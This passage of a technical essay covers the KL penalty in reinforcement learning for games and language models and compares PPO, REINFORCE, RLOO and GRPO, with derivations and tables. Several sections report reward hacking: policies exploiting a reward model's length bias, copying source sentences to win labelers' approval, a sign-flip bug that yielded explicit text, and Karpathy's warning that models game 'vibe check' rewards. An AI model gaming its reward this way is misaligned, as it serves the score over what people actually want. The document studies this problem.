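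| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy's weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL loss | 1,400 |
| The same, with the KL loss and the strategy summaries $z$ | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent remained far weaker than the game's easiest opponent. When reinforcement learning started from the imitation policy, it added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved alone. Adding the KL loss raised that gain to 464 points. The loss made reinforcement learning work much better, as it did in Minecraft. It was not protecting AlphaStar from an inaccurate reward, because the game result is an exact reward.

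The size of the effect depends partly on the opponents in the test. Seventeen of them followed plans the researchers had picked by hand, such as an early rush or flying units, and the other 40 were early agents from the full league. All of them had learned from human data, so an agent that had kept a wide range of human strategies was well prepared for them. The gap might be smaller against opponents that play nothing like people. The researchers also added the components in a fixed order, so the 140 points for $z$ are what it contributed on top of the KL loss, and it might have contributed more alone.

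One stated aim was to prepare AlphaStar for human opponents, which is different from making it play like them. Diego Schwimer, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, found its strategies and style "entirely its own". Its human-like pace came from limits the developers imposed separately, including a cap of 22 actions in any five seconds. The human data did have some effect on style, but as a side effect. AlphaStar can select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, but it doesn't seem to take advantage of this, and Vinyals and colleagues think that is because of its human starting point. The claim about human-like play fits Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, much better, because Cicero needed human players to cooperate with it to do well.

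AlphaGo had no penalty, but it also benefited from the variety in human play, because the imitation policy guided its search. The policy being trained did not need to preserve that variety.

### The reasons given in language work

The form of the penalty that later became standard in RLHF appeared in work on music and chemistry. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to write melodies and propose drug-like molecules. They rewarded melodies for following rules of music theory, but did not believe the rules fully captured what makes a tune pleasant. Earlier work on text had used imitation only to get started, and reinforcement learning had then overwritten what the network learned from data. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the imitation-trained network and penalized divergence from it. They wanted to preserve what the data had taught, keep the outputs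 varied and limit the damage from an incomplete reward. AlphaStar's developers shared the first two aims.

A little algebra separates the part of the penalty that keeps outputs varied from the part that keeps them plausible:

$$-\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \;=\; H(\pi) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, so it favours variety. The other term favours answers that are likely under the reference policy. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version without the entropy term. Its best policy is deterministic and takes the action with the highest combined score in each situation. With the entropy term included, the best policy keeps some probability on the alternatives.

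Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to language models trained on human comparisons. In one task, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continued a passage from a novel for 24 tokens, and labelers picked the happiest of four continuations. In another, they picked the most vividly descriptive. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to encourage variety and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In these two tasks, they asked labelers to judge only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

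The penalty therefore covered part of the task that the reward left out. Rewarding only cheerfulness does not train a model to write sentences that follow from the passage, but a model that stays near ordinary fiction will mostly write such sentences. Using the penalty this way is close to keeping the model human-like for its own sake, which is its purpose in games according to the claim.

The penalty still let the trained model move far from the original. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target, which was 10 for the happy continuations. At 10, a typical continuation from the trained model is about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely under that model as under the original. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's in 88% of cases.

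*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. It gives two purposes for penalizing divergence from the reference policy. First, the penalty encourages exploration and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Second, it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The InstructGPT paper later used the same form of penalty and emphasized that it protects against over-optimizing the reward model. None of these reasons is about safety in the sense of preventing harm to people.

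### What happens when optimization goes too far

Optimizing for human preferences worked well up to a point. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model to the ones the posts' writers had supplied. For a model ten times larger, trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%.

To find where optimizing against a reward model stops improving summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early version of theirs, using a range of penalty strengths, and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more, the labelers' judgments fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions. With the most optimization, summaries that scored higher were generally ones people liked less. These results date from 2020 and describe one early reward model, so the point at which quality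 peaked does not carry over to current systems.

A reward model learns from comparisons among a narrow range of summaries, and optimization moves the policy out of that range. ROUGE, an older measure that scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with a human-written one, also became less reliable on summaries from an optimized policy. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. The learned reward model agreed with labelers on 62% of those later pairs.

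The penalty is less useful against reward model errors that the policy can exploit with ordinary-looking text. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model was biased towards long summaries. When labelers had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while other people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The trained policy wrote longer summaries, and differences in length explain about a third of its advantage over the imitation-trained model of the same size. A slightly longer summary is not unusual under the reference policy, so the penalty does little to discourage it.

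Ziegler and colleagues' own summarization experiments were an even clearer case. Their policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, probably because some of them checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The pretrained model already copied sometimes, so copying more did not produce text that was unusual for it. Copying did help with accuracy, as 29 of 30 copied news summaries made only claims that the article supported, compared with 6 of 30 from the pretrained model.

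Ziegler and colleagues also tried to keep the reward model valid as the policy changed. They collected comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model on them, 19 times in a run. This helped with summarization but made no difference to the style tasks. The process was also hard to manage, because a labeler's careless work might enter the reward model before anyone noticed. Ziegler's team recommended collecting comparisons in large batches instead, and Stiennon and colleagues did so.

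The strength of the penalty may matter less than how far the policy has moved from its starting point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true one, so they could measure it throughout training. At a given divergence from the starting policy, runs with and without a penalty had about the same true score. The penalty made runs settle at a smaller divergence, which has much the same effect as stopping early.

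#### Karpathy's AlphaGo

In 2024, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who left OpenAI that year, explained the problem with a thought experiment about AlphaGo. As The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* describes it, people would compare Go positions and pick the ones they prefer. About 100,000 such comparisons would train a reward model, and AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the model scores highly. Karpathy expects this to go badly, because a position can look good without being a winning one. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, he calls the reward model for language "just a vibe check" and warns that the policy will learn to game it if RLHF runs too long.

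Karpathy's thought experiment is useful because it changes only AlphaGo's reward, not the game. His version would need a penalty to keep it near positions that people can judge, while the real AlphaGo played the same game without one. The real program's value network was also learned and fallible, but it was trained on the results of finished games. In Karpathy's version, losing a game would never correct the reward model.

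Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown reinforcement learning with real rewards for language models in an open domain, at scale. Verifiable rewards have since made such training routine for mathematics and code. Summarizing an article and telling a joke, which were his examples, still have no equivalent of winning the game.

### The best policy under the penalty

The same penalty that prevents a policy from exploiting the reward model can also prevent it from using a good but unusual answer. The formula for the optimal policy makes this precise. For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

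$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

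$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Ziegler and colleagues used this formula to check their training. With a sentiment classifier as the reward, they drew many continuations from the original model and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the best achievable reward. PPO was still well short of it after two million training continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences the estimate would have required too many samples, because the original model rarely writes the continuations that the best policy favours.

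The formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the strength of the evidence to get an updated belief. Here the reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, attributes this reading to Korbak and colleagues (2022). On this reading, the penalty is part of the goal, since the reference policy contains information about good text that the reward model lacks. The reading also explains collapse. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the evidence overwhelms the prior, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead over the next one.

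Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy at $\beta = 1$ | Best policy at $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.96 |

At $\beta = 1$, C has a weight of $0.01 \times e^3$, or about 0.20. The three weights add up to about 1.69, so C's probability is 0.12. At $\beta = 0.3$, the exponential factor in C's weight rises from about 20 to about 22,000, and C gets most of the probability.

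The stronger penalty reduces how often the policy produces C from 96% to 12%. This is better if C is nonsense that the reward model overrates, but it wastes most of C's value if C is an excellent answer that people rarely think of. The formula doesn't distinguish the two cases, because C is an improbable answer with a high score in both. The right $\beta$ depends on how reliable the score is for answers that the reference policy rarely gives.

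#### Move 37

In Go the score can be trusted completely, so a penalty would have a real cost. Take move 37, with its one in 10,000 chance of coming from a human, and suppose that it wins 55% of the time while the usual moves win half the time. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it is worth 0.1 more than the alternatives. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best penalized policy would play it about once in 3,700 tries. It would play the move half the time only if $\beta$ fell to about 0.011. (This treats the move as a single choice and holds the rest of the game fixed.)

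In AlphaGo's search, the pull towards a human move weakened each time the search visited that move, whereas a KL penalty with a fixed $\beta$ stays equally strong as evidence accumulates. Baker and colleagues partly avoided this problem in Minecraft by repeatedly halving the weight on their loss.

However, removing the penalty would not have been enough to find move 37, which AlphaGo found by searching. A policy that tries a move once in 10,000 visits to a position has very little chance to learn that the move is good.

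### Resetting or removing the reference policy

If the penalty were needed only because reward models make mistakes, a model trained with verifiable rewards should not need it. Several groups dropped it for such training in 2025. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model without the penalty on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Their model scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while a DeepSeek model trained from the same base scored 47% with twice as many training steps.

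The comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because *DAPO* combines several changes. One of them addresses the loss of variety that the penalty used to limit. Yu and colleagues saw their policy's entropy collapse early in training, so they relaxed the cap on how much a single update can raise a token's probability, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability. They still needed a way to keep the policy exploring, even though they no longer needed protection from a faulty reward model.

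DeepSeek took a middle course with R1. According to its 2025 paper in *Nature*, it kept a weak penalty but replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 training steps. The formula for the best policy shows what this does. If training reached the optimum before each reset, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ would apply again every time, and after $k$ rounds the policy would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

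This is the best policy for a penalty $k$ times weaker. In the example with three answers and $\beta = 1$, the probability of C would go from 0.01 to 0.12 after one round, 0.59 after two and 0.93 after three. Resetting therefore limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it eventually goes. That makes sense when the reward is reliable and the danger is a sudden, damaging change. Resetting would only delay the shift to C if the reward model overrated it.

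Removing the penalty may also change less than it seems to. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much earlier ability models lost when they learned new tasks by reinforcement learning or by SFT. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less, even without a KL penalty. Forgetting depended closely on how far the model had moved from its original policy, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning moved it less because it learns from the model's own answers, so it tends to settle on a solution that was already fairly likely. SFT pulls the model towards the answers in the dataset, including ones it would almost never have written.

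This is compatible with the argument in *DAPO* that reasoning models have to move far from their starting point, because the nearest solution to a hard problem can still be far away. *RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with SFT and does not set a limit on how far a long run can move the model.

It also doesn't explain why AlphaStar and the Minecraft agent, which learned from their own play too, did much worse without a penalty. A likely reason is that they needed skills, such as smelting iron or flying aircraft, that earned no reward for a long time. A model solving a math problem uses most of its relevant skills in every answer, so the reward keeps reinforcing them. If this explanation is right, a language model trained on long tasks with tools could have the same trouble, since a skill needed late in the task may earn no reward until the model can complete the earlier steps.

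### What the penalty does for safety

The penalty protects against one specific danger, which is that the policy finds text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. It does not make the reference policy's own behaviour any safer. For two answers $a$ and $b$, the formula for the best policy gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

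If the reward model gives both answers the same score, their relative probability does not change. An insulting summary that the reference policy writes a tenth as often as a polite one will remain a tenth as likely, unless the labelers' comparisons trained the reward model to score it lower. Stiennon and colleagues warn that their models can produce offensive or biased summaries, because they were trained to summarize Reddit posts, which often contain such material. Where the reward model does score such a summary lower, the penalty slows the correction, because it discourages moving away from a bad habit as much as moving away from a good one.

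An accident during Ziegler and colleagues' experiments shows that a model can stay coherent without being safe. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what labelers rated worst. On its own, this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the net effect was to keep the model close to natural language, so its output stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

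The supposed contrast between games and language has therefore been misleading about both. It would lead a developer to drop the penalty from an agent that plays to win, even though doing so removed most of the benefit of reinforcement learning in AlphaStar's simplified tests. It would also lead the developer to rely on the penalty for safety in a chatbot, where it preserves whatever faults the starting model has. Whether a policy needs a penalty depends more on whether its reward can be wrong and whether training will erase skills before they become useful.

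## Treating a whole answer as one action: PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO

OpenAI used PPO to update InstructGPT's weights based on the reward and the penalty. Earlier researchers had tested PPO mostly on simulated robots and Atari video games, where an agent takes many actions in an episode and collects rewards along the way. PPO therefore includes methods for working out which actions deserve credit, such as a value function that is usually about as large as the policy. OpenAI kept these methods even though it described its task as a bandit, with one answer and one score.

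### Two descriptions of answering a prompt

Whether a language model needs that machinery depends partly on what counts as an action. There are two common descriptions, and neither matches Go exactly:

| | A game of Go | Each token as an action | The whole answer as one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The board | The prompt and the tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | A move | The next token | A complete answer |
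| What happens next | The opponent replies | The token joins the text | The episode ends |
| Actions per episode | About 75 for each player | From a few dozen to many thousands | One |

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* associates PPO with treating each token as an action. It associates treating the whole answer as one action with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, and with GRPO, which DeepSeek used for R1.

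Treating a whole answer as one action makes the task a contextual bandit. The learner sees a context (here, the prompt), takes one action and gets one score, and its action doesn't affect which context comes next. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) traces this approach to machine translation before large language models, when researchers treated a full translated sentence as a single action and trained on feedback from users.

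Text is an unusual environment even when each token is treated as a separate action, because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token. Nothing outside the model responds while it writes, so the only randomness comes from its own sampling. A Go player can't settle all its moves in advance, because the right ones depend on the opponent's replies, but a language model loses nothing by committing to a whole answer at once.

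Language-model training also normally omits discounting. Many reinforcement learning systems multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step before it arrives, so that an agent prefers earlier rewards. With a factor of 0.99, the reward for a correct answer after 1,000 tokens would shrink to about 0.00004 of its full value. Setting the factor to 1 removes this penalty on length, since a long answer can be as correct as a short one.

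In practice, RLHF treated an answer partly as a series of actions and partly as a single one, because the KL penalty applies at every token and the reward model's score only at the last. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes a mismatch between PPO, which was designed for feedback at each step, and a task that provides it only once.

### Why the two gradients are the same

Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, shows that when the reward comes only at the end, the basic gradient is the same whether we treat each token or the whole answer as an action. He was correcting his earlier claim on the podcast that treating each token as an action makes the gradient noisier.

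The log-probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is, as before, a sum over the tokens:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. If the whole answer is one action with reward $R(y)$, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of this logarithm by the reward:

$$g_{\text{answer}} = R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

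If each token is an action, REINFORCE multiplies each token's gradient by $G_t$, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards:

$$g_{\text{token}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

With a terminal reward, every $r_k$ is zero except the last, which is $R(y)$. Then $G_t$ equals $R(y)$ at every token, and the two gradients are identical. AlphaGo's self-play update has the same form, since it multiplies the gradient of every move by the result of the game.

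The two forms differ if each token gets its own reward. The answer-level form multiplies each token's gradient by the total reward, including rewards that came before that token. The token could not have affected those, so they only add noise. Suppose each of 100 tokens independently gets a reward of +1 or −1 with even odds. The factor on the last token's gradient then has a variance of about 100 in the answer-level form and 1 in the token-level form. The token-level form is therefore better when the per-token rewards are good, which is the opposite of what Jang said on the podcast.

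He had also said that variance grows with the square of the length. This can happen, but the choice of description doesn't cause it. The gradient is a sum of $T$ terms, and its variance includes a covariance for each of the $T(T-1)/2$ pairs of terms. An answer of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs. If the terms in most pairs vary together, the variance grows roughly as the square of the length in both forms.

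Jang doubts that per-token rewards are available for most tasks, because whether an answer is helpful or a program passes its tests usually depends on the whole answer or program. Zhong and colleagues found one way to get them. They first trained a model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reward equals $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's, plus a constant for each prompt. That log is a sum over tokens, so each token gets a share of the reward. PPO with these shares beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, and matched it with an eighth of the data. But the shares come from a model's estimate of what people prefer, so they can be wrong in the same ways as a reward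 model.

### What Ahmadian and colleagues removed from PPO

The algebra covers only the basic gradient, to which PPO adds a good deal. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) removed those additions in *Back to Basics* to see which ones RLHF needs.

Ahmadian and colleagues argued that most of PPO's components exist to control noisy gradients. An agent that starts from random weights tries very different actions, so its gradient varies a lot from batch to batch and one bad update can ruin the policy. A language model starts from pretraining and SFT, which have already made nearly everything it could write very unlikely. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of a reply, the model gave about 60% of its probability to the most likely token and over 90% to the top 16.

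Ahmadian and colleagues first varied $\lambda$, a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how PPO scores each token. At 1, PPO relies on the final result, which is noisy but right on average. At lower values, it relies more on the value function's predictions, which are steadier but may be biased. The researchers trained policies with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and reward rose with each increase.

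PPO can make several updates with the same batch of answers, so the policy gradually drifts away from the one that wrote them. PPO limits this drift by clipping. It takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. In these experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Removing it, and then the ratio as well, did not worsen the results and may have improved them slightly.

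This left a plain token-level policy gradient that still used a value network as its baseline, a number subtracted from the reward so that only better-than-expected results count as good. A baseline $B$ reduces noise without changing the average gradient, as long as it does not depend on which token the policy picks. Cai gives the short proof, which uses the fact that the probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1:

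$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi}\big[B\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big] = B\,\nabla \sum_{y_t}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = B\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The baseline can be any such number, so it need not come from a network. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two that need no network, both with the whole answer as one action. The first was a running average of all rewards so far. The second is used in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Without a value network, training has to hold only the policy, the reference policy and the reward model in memory, which is three models instead of four.

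They tested the methods on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' work and on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's output beat the dataset's own reference summary or preferred reply:

| Method | Action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient, value network | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
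| REINFORCE, running average | Answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | Answer | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Treating the whole answer as one action, instead of each token, made little difference, as expected from Jang's algebra. The two gradients differ slightly here because the KL penalty is applied per token. The larger gains came from removing PPO's additions and from comparing several answers to the same prompt, which requires more sampling.

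PPO is probably better than its 32.0% on Llama suggests. Its replies in that run averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the plain policy gradient and about 60 for RLOO with four answers, so something may have gone wrong in training.

Ahmadian and colleagues also tested RAFT, an even simpler method that keeps the best of several answers and trains the model to imitate it. RLOO did better in all six comparisons where both methods used the same number of answers per prompt. RLOO also learns from the bad answers, which RAFT discards. When the researchers added random noise to the reward, RAFT's performance fell more than RLOO's, because noise can change which answer scores highest.

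These results cover models of about 7 billion parameters and a context of 512 tokens. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers, and Ahmadian and colleagues did not study over-optimization of the reward model. The evidence that RLHF can do without most of PPO is fairly strong for short answers, but it doesn't show whether the same is true when a model reasons for thousands of tokens before answering.

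### GRPO compares answers to the same question

DeepSeek's reasoning models do write answers that long. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method behind them, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which replaces the value network with a group of answers to the same question. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for the $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $d$ is their standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, but four are enough to see how the formula works. Suppose one answer is correct and earns 1, and the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

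| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None to score | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | None to score |

Rare successes and rare failures both get advantages that are large in magnitude. If all four answers earn the same score, the numerator is zero and the group provides no learning signal. In the case with one correct answer, RLOO would give +1 and −0.33, the same three-to-one ratio, so GRPO's advantage differs from RLOO's only in scale. That scale depends on the question, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

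GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. When a correct solution includes a mistake and its correction, training reinforces both, just as AlphaGo's self-play training reinforced the blunders in games it won. GRPO relies on averaging over many answers to separate the useful steps from the mistakes.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, and DeepSeek found that the clipping range matters a great deal. A narrow range can cut off the gradient for many tokens and make the model worse, while a wide one can make training unstable. In the first stage of reinforcement learning for R1, the upper limit let a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping took effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping hardly matters, but they made less use of old answers than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the policy had changed 15 times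 before it trained on the last batch.

DeepSeek also moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token, so the total penalty tends to grow with the length of the answer, and DeepSeek suggests that this may discourage long answers. That would hardly matter for a summary but could limit a model that needs to reason at length.

### A setting inherited from robots and video games

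DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly matched GRPO with $\lambda$ at 1.0. Most of GRPO's apparent advantage in this test therefore came from the choice of $\lambda$, although GRPO still saves memory and tuning effort because it has no value network.

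PPO estimates a token's advantage by adding up surprises. With $V(s_t)$ for the value function's prediction just before token $t$, and no discounting, the surprise $\delta_t$ and the advantage $\hat{A}_t$ are

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} \lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The prediction after the final token is set to zero. At $\lambda = 1$, all the predictions in between cancel, so the advantage is the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. When $\lambda$ is lower, later surprises get less weight. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a surprise at the end of an answer has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier, and about $5\times10^{-23}$ for a token 1,000 steps earlier.

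This does no damage if the value function's estimate falls as soon as something goes wrong. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, makes a fatal mistake and gets a reward of 0 when the answer ends 100 tokens later. A good value function might drop to 10% right after the mistake, which gives the mistake a surprise of −0.4 at full weight. A poor one stays at 50% until the end, where the surprise is −0.5, and by the time that surprise is passed back to the mistake, it has shrunk to −0.003. At $\lambda = 1$ the mistake gets −0.5 with either value function, but with the poor one every other token gets −0.5 too.

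It is hard to predict from half of a reasoning model's answer how good the whole will be. DeepSeek points out that these models often revise what they have written, so an early mistake may not matter by the end. A value function would have to predict whether the model will correct it.

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces the default $\lambda$ of 0.95 to Atari and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robot control. In those tasks, rewards accumulate over the episode, so the total is noisy and reducing the noise is worth some bias. When the only reward comes at the end, as in AlphaGo, a different compromise is needed. The advantage AlphaGo's designers tried corresponds to $\lambda = 1$, so the setting that caused trouble for language models did not come from Go.

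### Value functions trained with more care

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance saw PPO's failure on long answers as a reason to repair the value function. When they applied standard PPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, its answers quickly became much shorter and it scored 5.6% on AIME, the mathematics competition that *DAPO* also used.

They found that the problem began before training. Developers usually start the value network as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI did, because both read text and return a number. But a reward model learns to score finished answers, so it gives low scores to unfinished ones. The score rises as an answer grows, so each token appears to have improved the answer. These false gains add up most for the earliest tokens, which PPO then favours at the expense of later ones, so the answers get shorter. Something similar may explain the 16.5-token replies in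 Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama run, though they don't give a cause.

Yuan and colleagues' first fix was to freeze the policy and train the value network on the actual results of the policy's answers before any reinforcement learning. Their second was to set $\lambda$ to 1.0 for training the value network and lower for training the policy. The model's AIME score rose to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO with the same length limit.

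The best setting for the policy was not 1.0:

| $\lambda$ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1.00 | 29.4% |

DeepSeek and Ahmadian and colleagues had both found that PPO does best with $\lambda$ at 1.0. The results probably differ because the value networks differed in quality. A lower $\lambda$ relies more on the value network's predictions and less on the true but noisy result, which gives a steadier estimate of how much each token helped if the predictions are good, but adds errors if they are poor. Getting good predictions took care, since Yuan and colleagues' models did best with 100 steps of advance training for the value network and worse with 50 or 150.

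*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, went further by adjusting $\lambda$ to each answer's length $l$. It sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. At these settings a surprise has its full effect on the token where it occurs, and the effect fades over roughly the preceding 5% of the answer. The final result still has almost no direct effect on the opening tokens, so the method depends on the value network to detect progress along the way.

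*VAPO* reports 60% on AIME 2024, ten points above *DAPO*, which did not use a value network. Seven changes separate *VAPO* from standard PPO, which scored 5%. The score fell to 11% without the advance training of the value network and to 33% without the separate values of $\lambda$. Some of the other changes do not involve value functions, such as sampling each question 16 times and adding an imitation loss on correct answers. Removing either one still left a score of 54% or 55%, so the value network probably accounts for part of the lead over *DAPO*. The evidence comes from one company's experiments on one base model, mostly in mathematics.

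Later work has not settled the matter. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) accepts the results but questions on theoretical grounds how faithfully a value function can track a long chain of reasoning. In *Variance Reduction for Long-Horizon LLM-RL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe runs that improve for hundreds of steps and then suddenly collapse. They blame gradient noise that grows with length and sparse rewards, and propose a baseline that varies by token.

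*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead estimates one value per prompt before training starts. This value is the best achievable objective under a KL penalty, $\beta \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. In the earlier example with three answers and $\beta = 1$, $Z$ was about 1.69, so the value is about 0.52. Samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate it, and training then needs only one new answer per prompt instead of a group.

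### How little a pass or a fail tells the learner

All of these methods have to work with very little feedback. If a model passes a share $p$ of its attempts, the most that one result can tell it, in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $p$ is 50%. It falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and about 0.08 at 1%, because when a model nearly always fails, another failure adds little information. The limit applies to pass-or-fail checks. A reward model's score can take many values, so it may carry more information, though part of the score is error.

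GRPO has the same limit. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers has an 85% chance of containing no correct one, in which case it provides no gradient. A model needs a reasonable success rate before it can learn much from pass-or-fail results, and language models get that from pretraining. The Minecraft agent with random weights had a more extreme version of this problem.

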